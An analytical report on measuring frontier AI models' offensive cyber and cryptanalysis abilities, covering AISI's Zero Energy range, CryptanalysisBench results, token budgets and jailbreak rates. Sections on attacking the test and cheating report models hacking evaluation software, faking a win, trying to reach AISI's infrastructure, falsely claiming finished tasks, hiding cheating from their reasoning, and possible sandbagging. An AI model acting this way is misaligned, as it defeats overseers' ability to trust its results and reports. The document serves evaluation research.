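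According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models received only a machine with network access, without login details, and the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. A run counted as a success if the model obtained one particular administrator credential.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

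GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and several headlines used that time. Constantin (2026) also gives the median in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9 objects in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

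Success rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, since both reached 100%, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast and cost about 40% as much. For an attacker with many targets, that difference in speed and cost could matter more than a success rate a few percentage points higher.

AISI also noted that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. The behaviour bears on whether models only apply known attacks, but AISI inferred it from the models' records and did not score it.

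Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the released versions.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. The test therefore did not measure whether a model can stay hidden or keep its access once someone notices.
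- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first taking over the company's outward-facing computers.

The configuration error seems the most important of these for interpreting the result. The models had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy therefore gives strong evidence that they can move from a foothold to control of a well-built network, but much less evidence about whether they could have got in. AISI says the runs support OpenAI's Critical rating because the models carried out a new attack from start to finish. One could object that the error did part of the first step for them. A defender of the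 rating might reply that real networks contain configuration errors too, and that attackers often buy or steal a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Other differences from real life may have made the range harder. It is small and lacks cloud services, forgotten old systems and employees who might click on a bad link, all of which give real attackers more ways in. The models also had no internet access. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz adds that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the result. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test does not directly address thresholds based on uplift, such as Google DeepMind's.

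Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, yet the same model took over AISI's hardened network every time. These findings can both be true because Irregular's hardest challenges involve finding new flaws in individual products, while an attacker can take over a network by exploiting the way its parts fit together, even if every product in it is sound.

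### What 12 out of 12 proves

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still have a true success rate below 100%. If the runs are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of 12 straight successes is p^12. That chance is about 0.02% if p is 50% and 28% if p is 90%, so a model that fails one run in ten could easily produce a perfect record.

To find the lowest plausible rate, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the observed result would have a 5% chance:

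p^12 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

With 95% one-sided confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes give a lower bound of 76%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would reduce that bound to 66%, but an infrastructure fault caused the interruption, so the run should not count against the model.

The same method gives the following bounds for AISI's published range results:

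| Range | Model | Runs solved | True rate is above (95% one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% |

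If a model fails every attempt, testers need the highest plausible success rate instead. At a success rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p close to 3/n when n is large. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, gives the earlier figure of 3% for 100 failures. It is slightly too high for small n. After 12 failures, the highest plausible rate is 22%, but the rule gives 25%.

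GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show a real gap between it and the Astra models under the conditions of the test. Even if Sol had made only five attempts, its true success rate would probably be below 45%, while GPT-6.2 Astra's is probably above 78%. The failures do not prove that Sol could never take over Zero Energy, and AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent samples of whatever is being estimated. That is a fair assumption for estimating how often this model would take over Zero Energy, set up in this way, but not how often it would take over a hardened company network, because all 12 runs attacked the same network with the same configuration error. If that network happened to have one weakness that suits these models, they could succeed in all 12 runs and still fail on most other networks. A bound of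 78% for hardened networks in general would require something like one success on each of 12 different networks, chosen to be typical of the rest. At five months each, AISI would need five years to build them one after another.

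## Tests of code-breaking ability

Testers can measure code-breaking ability with targets that already exist, whereas a cyber range takes months to build. Cryptographers have entered hundreds of schemes in public competitions, each with a specification and working code, and a program can check a practical attack by running it. CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026, has 191 targets, most of them from these competitions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that the company helped academics build the benchmark so that others could study how well models break codes.

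The benchmark is distinct from Anthropic's own attacks on HAWK and on shortened AES, which became public at the same time. HAWK is not one of the benchmark's 191 targets, and Anthropic presents the benchmark as a way for others to continue the work. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote, in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, that Anthropic had used the benchmark to find these attacks.

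### Puzzles with planted flaws

Earlier tests mostly used exercises. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 capture-the-flag puzzles and 30 proofs from university courses. In a typical puzzle, the model receives a short, flawed encryption program and its output, and has to recover the hidden message. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 234.8 out of 300, compared with 267.0 for human experts. The top models beat the experts on the multiple-choice questions and came close to them on the proofs, but did much worse on the puzzles.

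Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can find planted mistakes, many of which are in textbooks. *CipherBank*, by Li, Pei and colleagues, offers a larger set of 2,358 decryption problems. Fluri and colleagues, however, class it with tests of toy ciphers, such as the Vigenère cipher, which people learned to break in the nineteenth century. Nobody planted the weaknesses in CryptanalysisBench, and for many of its schemes, nobody knows whether a usable weakness exists.

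### How a security game works

Each task is a security game, a contest with exact rules for what the attacker may see and what counts as winning. If the aim is to recover a cipher's key, for example, a program called the challenger picks a key and keeps it in a separate container, where the model cannot read it. The model can study the scheme's source code and ask the challenger for whatever the rules allow, such as encryptions of messages that the model chooses. It must then write a script that wins the game without further help. The testers run this script against a challenger that has picked new secrets, so a script that worked on one key only by luck will fail.

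This rerun also catches false claims that a task is finished. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, often made such claims after submitting something that was not an attack, such as an all-zero key. It broke none of the 49 schemes it tried.

The model has two hours to develop its attack, and the finished script has another two hours to run. Each model attempts every task twice, and a task counts as solved if either attack works. Models may use the internet to install tools but not to look up the scheme. Fluri and colleagues checked the logs and found no such searches.

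In some games, the model must forge a signature or find two files with the same hash. It has practically no chance of winning these by guessing, since a random guess at a 128-bit key is right one time in 2^128, so the testers can accept a single success. In other games, the model must tell two encryptions apart. It submits two messages, the challenger encrypts one of them, and the model must say which. It would be right half the time by guessing.

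For these games, Fluri and colleagues run the script 20 times and require at least 17 wins. A script that guesses has 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of wins and losses. The number of sequences with enough wins to pass is

1,140 (17 wins) + 190 (18 wins) + 20 (19 wins) + 1 (20 wins) = 1,351.

The chance of passing by luck is therefore 1,351 / 1,048,576, or about 0.13%. With a pass mark of 15, it would be about 2%.

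The strict pass mark can reject real breaks. Cryptographers would count a script that gives the right answer three times out of four as a break, but it would reach 17 wins only about 23% of the time. More rounds would separate weak attacks from luck more reliably, but would take more computing time.

### The tiers and the weakened variants

Of the 191 schemes, 183 come from the four NIST competitions: 15 block ciphers from the AES contest, 50 hash functions, 55 schemes for small devices and 63 post-quantum designs. The other eight are six well-known ciphers, a textbook example called FEAL-4, and AIMer, a Korean signature scheme.

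Tier 1 contains the 49 schemes for which someone has published a practical attack. Of its NIST candidates, only SIKE got past the second round. Tier 2 contains the other 142, for which Fluri and colleagues found either no practical attack or, in four cases, one too slow for Tier 1. A model may have no chance of breaking most of these at full strength, so there are also weakened variants at easy, medium and hard levels, meant to take about 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 steps to break.

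The benchmark gives each model eight processor cores. At a billion steps per second each, the cores could run about 2^46 steps in two hours. That is enough to break an easy variant with an attack that takes the expected number of steps. To break a hard one, the model has to find a much faster attack than expected, or the variant has to be weaker than intended.

For AES and ChaCha, two widely used ciphers, Fluri and colleagues used the shortened versions that cryptographers usually study. For most other schemes, Claude Opus 4.8 read the specification and proposed smaller parameters. Some of the resulting variants were faulty. In one variant of the hash function Twister, the shortened code never read the later part of the message, so it was easy to find two messages with the same hash. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have benefited, since it scored lowest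 on the hard variants.

A separate challenge set contains seven production ciphers, including AES and ChaCha. Each is reduced to the largest number of rounds that a published attack can break, and that attack would take more than 2^60 steps. For AES, that means seven of its ten rounds. To score, a model would need to find an attack that runs in two hours. A new method that reduced the seven-round attack from 2^100 steps to 2^90 would interest cryptographers but score nothing, because no one could run it. Fluri and colleagues suggest that a later version could accept theoretical attacks if models proved them in a formal proof system.

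### What the five models scored

Fluri and colleagues tested three Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. They could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work. They had access to Claude Mythos 5 only through their collaborators at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, full strength |
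|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

Older models did far worse on Tier 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34.

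On Tier 1, none of the five models broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE. The difficulty was mostly in carrying out the attack. Fluri and colleagues gave three of the models the published attack on each Tier 1 scheme, and SIKE still survived, because the models recognised the right method but could not turn it into working code in time. When Mythos 5 had sixteen hours instead of two, it broke SIKE after 8.9 hours and WalnutDSA after 3.5, and its Tier 1 total rose from 42 to 47. (Compact-LWE had apparently already fallen to an older Claude model, since only the other two resisted all eight Claude models in a separate comparison.)

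The same thing happened on many other tasks. Models usually found the right weakness, then ran out of time or handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. Some attempted a harder attack than necessary, such as recovering a key when a forgery would have been enough. So a failure on Tier 1 often indicates poor planning or slow programming, and only sometimes poor cryptanalysis.

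### What the models actually broke

In the full-strength column, the five models' success rates range from 4% to 9%, and together the models beat 14 different schemes. These wins don't necessarily show that the models can break schemes that had resisted practical attack, because the test only checks whether a script wins, and a script can win for reasons that have little to do with the scheme's mathematics. Fluri and colleagues therefore read the records of the models' work to find out what each attack had exploited.

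Only two of the 14 schemes, SpoC and KINDI, were broken through a flaw in the design. Two more, LIMA and DAGS, were broken because their specifications left something out, so a programmer could follow them exactly and still produce an insecure program. The other ten were broken through coding errors that made the designers' submitted software contradict the specification. In one of these, EMBLEM, a seven-bit shortfall was of no use to an attacker, but a coding error let a model win outright.

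Finding design flaws in two of the 135 schemes tested at full strength, or about 1.5%, is much less impressive than 14 breaks. On Tier 1, by contrast, about 78% of each model's wins exploited the scheme's design.

Wins on the weakened variants need the same sorting, because some exploited faults introduced by the weakening. Each model had eight or nine such wins, mostly on easy variants. As the tasks get harder, a smaller share of the wins comes from code-breaking. Mythos 5 beat 50 easy variants, 38 of them by attacking the scheme's mathematics. It beat 24 hard variants, but only about eight of those wins were real cryptanalysis, and only two of its 12 wins at full strength exploited design flaws. The other four models each beat 10 to 12 hard variants, with only about one win per model from real cryptanalysis. GLM-5.2's lead over Opus 4.8 on hard variants is therefore almost no evidence that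 it is the better code-breaker.

An attacker doesn't care why an attack works, and finding a coding error that reviewers missed is a useful skill for attackers and defenders alike. But software benchmarks such as CyberGym already measure that skill. Of the fourteen wins, only the two that exploited design flaws help show whether AI threatens the mathematics behind encryption.

### SpoC and KINDI

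SpoC is an encryption scheme for small devices that also detects tampering. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover its entire 128-bit key with only two requests to the challenger. The attack works on the complete scheme, whereas earlier public attacks worked only on shortened versions or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant. The flaw is in how SpoC uses its internal scrambling function, not in the function itself. Because both models arrived at the same two requests, Fluri and colleagues doubt that either was just lucky.

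KINDI lets two parties agree on a secret key. Most schemes of its type include a check that protects them from attackers who send altered messages and watch how the recipient responds. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time and published a proof that the scheme was secure without it, but the proof contains an error. Mythos 5 found a way to recover the secret key with the kind of attack that the check prevents.

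As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before, so the two flaws are better evidence of original work than any Tier 1 win. They were not necessarily hard to find, though. Fluri and colleagues describe the SpoC attack as simple and KINDI's weakness as a familiar pitfall. NIST adopted neither scheme, so few people may have kept looking for flaws in them. A patient specialist might have found both in a week if someone had funded the work. Even so, a model that could examine every neglected scheme that closely at the same time would be very useful to a standards body.

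Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents propose and test attacks, then reviewed the evidence to decide whether each finding was a break, a lesser defect or a gap in what the designers had covered. Eight published constructions failed. In each, the flaw was in what the designers had built directly on top of a hard mathematical problem. The problem itself is, as far as anyone knows, still hard. The flaws in SpoC and KINDI fit this pattern.

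### A newer run

The pattern may not last. On 20 November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an unreleased model, run on Tier 2 with the same setup as Fluri and colleagues used, had found collisions in the full version of the hash function Waterfall in 0.045 seconds on a single core. In July, Mythos 5 had broken only a weakened form of Waterfall.

MiniMax's results also complicate the sorting, because its model found deeper weaknesses in Blender and LOCKER, two of the ten schemes that had fallen to coding errors. The model found the errors in Blender's code as well, but it also broke the design and produced collisions in at most 2.3 seconds. With LOCKER's coding errors patched, it solved the underlying mathematical problem and recovered the shared secret in two seconds. It did something similar to a related scheme, ROLLO-I, in about six seconds. Both of these last attacks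 were on the hard problem itself, which had held in all eight of Naskrecki's cases.

The July sorting describes how the models won but does not show that the other designs were sound. CryptanalysisBench gives credit for any script that wins, so a model that finds a coding error gains nothing by looking for a deeper flaw. Two out of 14 is therefore best read as a minimum. To find out how many designs a model can break, testers would have to fix each coding error and run the task again. Fluri and colleagues chose not to fix any of the submitted code, partly because correcting and rechecking that many programs would be too much work, and partly because the corrected versions would no longer be the ones the designers had published.

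MiniMax's examples are a selection, so they cannot be compared with the success rates in the table. Its model also found more than a dozen unreported coding errors in Tier 2 software. One error, a single mistyped operator in the code for a signature scheme called DRS, let the model forge signatures in under a second using only the public key.

### Memory or reasoning

Since every Tier 1 scheme has a published attack, a model that breaks one might have worked out the attack or simply remembered it.

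The records sometimes show whether a model remembered an attack or worked it out. The Claude models recognised FEAL-4 almost immediately and named the classic attack on it. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 mentioned no earlier work and gave the whole cipher to a general-purpose solver, which recovered the key. That looks like independent work, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence. Models are instructed not to recall known solutions, and a model following that instruction could present a remembered attack as its own reasoning. On one scheme, Mythos 5 noted that "it was broken, known attacks exist", then reminded itself to work from first principles.

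Another way to study the effect of memory is to give models the published attacks and see how much they help. With the attacks available, Opus 4.8 went from 36 Tier 1 breaks to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. In about half of the successful cases, the model never opened the document. Sonnet 5 once decided that the file was a leaked solution and avoided it. On another scheme, reading the paper made Sonnet 5 do worse, because it attempted the long published attack and missed a forgery that it had found in seconds without help. Since Mythos 5 gained so little, unfamiliarity with the literature probably wasn't why it failed to break the remaining schemes. The experiment doesn't show how much memory helped it with the 42 it broke without the published attacks.

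AIMer provides a cleaner test because Biryukov and two co-authors published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, and every training cutoff the developers have disclosed is from January 2026 or earlier. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by running it with one secret under many public settings, known as IVs. It becomes easier as the attacker sees more IVs, and the published method takes about 33 hours with 11 IVs or about an hour with 15.

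Fluri and colleagues gave six models the same problem with different numbers of IVs. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 recovered the secret with both 150 and 25 IVs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did so only with unlimited IVs. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none reproduced the main published method, which is the harder of the paper's two. This suggests that the models were reasoning, since a model that had memorised the paper would probably have used its best idea somewhere. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 also found a trick that is not in the paper and needs only about 24 IVs, compared with about 109 for the paper's simpler method.

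The results are also erratic. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both failed with unlimited IVs, which should have been the easiest version. Fluri and colleagues found that success depended on whether a model wrote its own solver or used a standard mathematics package, which ran out of memory or never finished. The failures with 11 IVs mean little, because even the published attack would have needed far more than two hours. Fluri and colleagues call the AIMer evidence suggestive rather than decisive, which seems right for a single scheme. They recommend adding new attacks to the benchmark while they are too recent for the models to have seen.

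### Attacking the test instead of the scheme

When they could not break a full-strength scheme, most models spent their remaining time trying to break the software that runs the game. They looked for hidden functions in the challenger or tried to submit a forbidden request in a slightly different format. GPT-5.5 was the most persistent and ran hundreds of automated sessions in a single attempt. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and created a fake copy that reported a win, which the verifier accepted.

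Fluri and colleagues now separate these attempts from real attacks, but the episode shows why an automatic test's score is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The records of surprising successes are also worth reading, because a model that is better at hacking may be better at exploiting flaws in a cryptography test without being any better at cryptography.

Opus 4.8, by contrast, built its own copy of the scheme, checked the copy against the challenger, tried a real attack and reported that it had failed.

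The instructions may have encouraged the other models. They tell every model that its scheme can be broken efficiently and that it is not finished until it wins. The first statement may well be false for a full-strength scheme with no known practical attack. A model that believes it and finds nothing wrong with the mathematics might reasonably conclude that the weakness must be elsewhere.

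## How test conditions change the result

Telling a model that an efficient attack exists may affect how hard it tries. Testers also choose the tools, prompts, time and number of attempts it gets. Using such choices to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and two careful teams that do it differently can get very different scores from the same model.

### Token budgets

The amount of computing a model may use has the clearest measured effect. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compared caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on hacking puzzles. It estimated each model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the larger cap raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about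 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because only six of AISI's tasks take a skilled person eight hours or more.

The token cap also affected the apparent rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

A low token cap affects results most on long tasks. AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. No model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

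Individual runs are cheap, even with large token caps, but running many tasks repeatedly becomes expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported an average cost of around $10 per run with a cap of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before.

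Extra budget helps only if the model can use it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that often hit its token limit on the Cybench puzzles but gained almost nothing from a much higher limit, apparently because it was using the tokens without making progress. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, and on a test of defensive security work, more expensive runs were not always better. According to AISI, models before around November 2025 tended to level off quickly, while newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

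Even a limit of 50 million tokens may be too low to measure a model's full ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports results for ten models on AISI's puzzles. All ten were still improving when they reached that limit, so their scores are lower bounds.

Testers run out of time as well as tokens. AISI had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. The median successful run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, so AISI had little time to test whether a different set-up would have worked better.

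### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A tester who makes only ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, and may report that the model can't do the task.

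| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row roughly describes the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which it solved in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% is its true success rate, one tester could report that figure and another could report a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and both would be right. The 30% figure is more useful to someone who gets a single attempt, and the 97% figure to someone who can keep trying.

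Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. AISI defines it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 1% succeed, the cost per success is about $1,000, which many criminals could afford.

The formula relies heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt against half of all networks and no chance against the rest. Its average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen network will succeed only 43% of the time. If it always beats one network in a hundred and never beats the others, 100 attempts on one network are no more likely to succeed than one. Whenever the chance of success differs between targets, the true figure is lower than the one the formula gives for the average chance.

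Models also repeat themselves. In tests outside cybersecurity, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models resubmit answers within a run without telling them whether they were right. On three of the benchmarks, 92% to 100% of runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Submitting one wrong idea fifty times is closer to making one attempt than fifty. Separate runs avoid some of this repetition, but the model has the same blind spots in each run.

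On a live network, a failed attack may alert the defenders and lower the odds that later attempts succeed. The odds can improve if later attempts use information gained from earlier ones.

### Safeguards

Testing with safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy, is the right choice for measuring ability. With safeguards on, a refusal can look like a failure or leave no score at all, as with the two models that Fluri and colleagues could not test.

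To estimate what the public could do with a model, testers have to leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests got past Astra's refusals, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had that same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten phrasings of a request would get through at least once 59% of the time with Astra and over 99% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol.

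Those figures are probably too high for a real attacker, because OpenAI works to make each attempt affect the next. It applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk, and its safeguards take earlier conversations into account, so a suspicious first request should make the second less likely to succeed. But an attacker may find one wording that works every time, in which case the average refusal rate hardly matters.

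### Scaffolds, hints and extra training

A scaffold partly determines how much of its token budget a model can use. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so for its 50-million-token runs AISI used a tool that condensed the earlier history as the work went on. AISI could not say precisely how much of a model's performance came from the scaffold rather than the model.

Scaffolds can also give a model feedback on whether its answers are correct. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, models gained 12.4 percentage points from resubmitting answers with this feedback and 8.4 points without it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found no statistically significant effect of feedback on that benchmark, and the tasks aren't hacking tests. Still, giving a model this feedback in a cyber test is fair, since a real attacker can usually see whether an exploit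 has worked.

Opus 4.8 broke nine more schemes when it had papers describing the published attacks. Fluri and colleagues think the papers helped mainly by directing models to an attack they could complete, and much less by supplying ideas they lacked.

The effect of specialised training is harder to isolate. The closest published comparison is between the two versions of Mythos Preview, the later of which solved The Last Ones twice as often. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* calls the later version a new checkpoint, meaning one saved at a different point in training. The two may differ in much more than their hacking training, and ten attempts with each are too few to rule out luck. This gap in the evidence matters because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and testing the original sets no firm limit on what the retrained model could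 do.

### Seven-round AES

Anthropic's attack on a shortened version of AES shows several of these factors. A researcher built a scaffold that let Claude Mythos Preview propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked it to improve on the best known attacks. At first, the model would not engage with the problem. According to Anthropic, early runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

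The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and that they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the scaffold to call for new ideas, and came up with some that would help against six rounds. The researcher asked why it wasn't attacking seven.

Over the next three days, Claude generated several hundred million tokens and received only three substantive messages, with instructions to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, to stop trying to switch to another cipher, and to aim for hard findings worth publishing. None of the messages contained any cryptography. The discovery took about a week. By the time Claude had refined the attack, it had produced a billion output tokens, and the project had cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access.

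The resulting attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones of its type, depending on how one measures the running time, a reduction of about 8 to 10 bits. Nobody can use it, because it works on only seven of the ten rounds and needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. At a billion messages a second, collecting them would take more than a quadrillion years, and speeding up the attacker's own calculations does not reduce that time.

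Checking the theoretical attack was slow because nobody can run it. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the argument and writing the paper, and the company also consulted academics. The HAWK attack, which took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify, was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish. People can easily spend longer checking a theoretical attack than the model spent discovering it, and a token budget doesn't include that time.

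Anthropic describes the discovery as almost entirely autonomous, which seems right for the mathematics. But the researcher deserves some credit for choosing the cipher and the number of rounds, rejecting easy results and not letting Claude switch to another problem. The researcher gave Claude no clue about where to look, but did tell it which results were not good enough.

The scaffold, the number of rounds and the amount of computing changed along with the prompts, so the evidence doesn't show that one message turned a failure into a discovery. To isolate the effect of encouragement, Anthropic would have had to run the project many times with and without it, at $100,000 per run. Still, the model's first answer was a very poor guide to its ability.

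### Too little help and too much

A benchmark with the usual limits would have missed this result. A billion output tokens is 20 times AISI's cap of 50 million, and the true gap is larger because the cap also counts input tokens. The AES project cost about 10,000 times as much as an average run on AISI's puzzles. CryptanalysisBench allows two hours and does not accept theoretical attacks.

Fixed budgets are still useful because they let testers compare models under equal conditions, on enough tasks to give a stable success rate. The AES project gives no success rate, but it shows what a well-funded group can get from a model on one chosen target, which is closer to what a government worried about hostile states needs to know. As tokens get cheaper, it will also become a better guide to what smaller groups can do.

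Testers can also help the model too much. If an expert steps in every time it gets stuck, the result measures the expert and the model together. How much help is acceptable depends on the danger threshold being tested. Each hint weakens the evidence that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level. A test of uplift, however, needs a human helper, preferably one no more skilled than the attackers being considered.

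A model can get help by accident, as with the configuration error in Zero Energy, or by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the test or probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure.

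If a model cheats successfully and nobody notices, its score overstates its ability. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests to catch cheating, and to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has affected the results. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing group. Large budgets may make the problem worse, since they give a model more time to try cheating after legitimate approaches fail.

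### Models that hold back

Elicitation can also fail because the model is not trying. The worrying case is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. To underperform only during tests, a model would have to recognize them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, and that this threatens tests of dangerous abilities, including cyber benchmarks such as CyberGym and Cybench.

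Training may be part of the reason models recognise tests. A forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, argues that developers train models on evaluations, so the models memorise particular tests or learn to recognise what tests have in common. Cyber tests are probably fairly easy to recognise, because they can include features that are rare in real companies, such as a flag hidden in a database or a network that no employee uses.

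A model's awareness that it is being tested could shift its score in either direction. It might deliberately do worse to hide an ability, or refuse an attack to look well behaved. It might also attack more freely than it would in real life, because it assumes nobody can get hurt.

There is little public evidence from 2026 that models deliberately fail cyber tests. AISI's cheating study is evidence against this, since a model that attacks the evaluation software to get the answer is evidently trying to succeed. That is only weak reassurance, because the same model could behave differently on a test where a high score would lead to restrictions.

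The study also casts doubt on two obvious ways to detect sandbagging, asking the model and reading the reasoning it writes as it works. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. A model that can cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning could presumably sandbag in the same way.

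The early AES runs show that a model can underperform badly without intending to. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was hiding an ability. It seems to have accepted the common view that AES is too well studied to be worth attacking. Its score on those runs would still have been zero, the same as if it had lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

Testers can check whether a model is holding back by varying the prompt and the budget. If a few words of encouragement raise the score sharply, the earlier score mostly reflected a lack of effort. If nothing changes, testers have somewhat better evidence of a real limit, though they may just have tried the wrong words. Doubts about effort apply only to failures, because holding back cannot help a model take over a network. On Zero Energy, they apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but not to the 23 successful runs by the two Astra models.

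## What evaluation reports disclose and how they are checked

Readers of a published score have to rely on the developer to explain which model version it tested, under what conditions, and how often the model failed. Developers put most of this in a system card or a separate safety report.

### What three developers disclose

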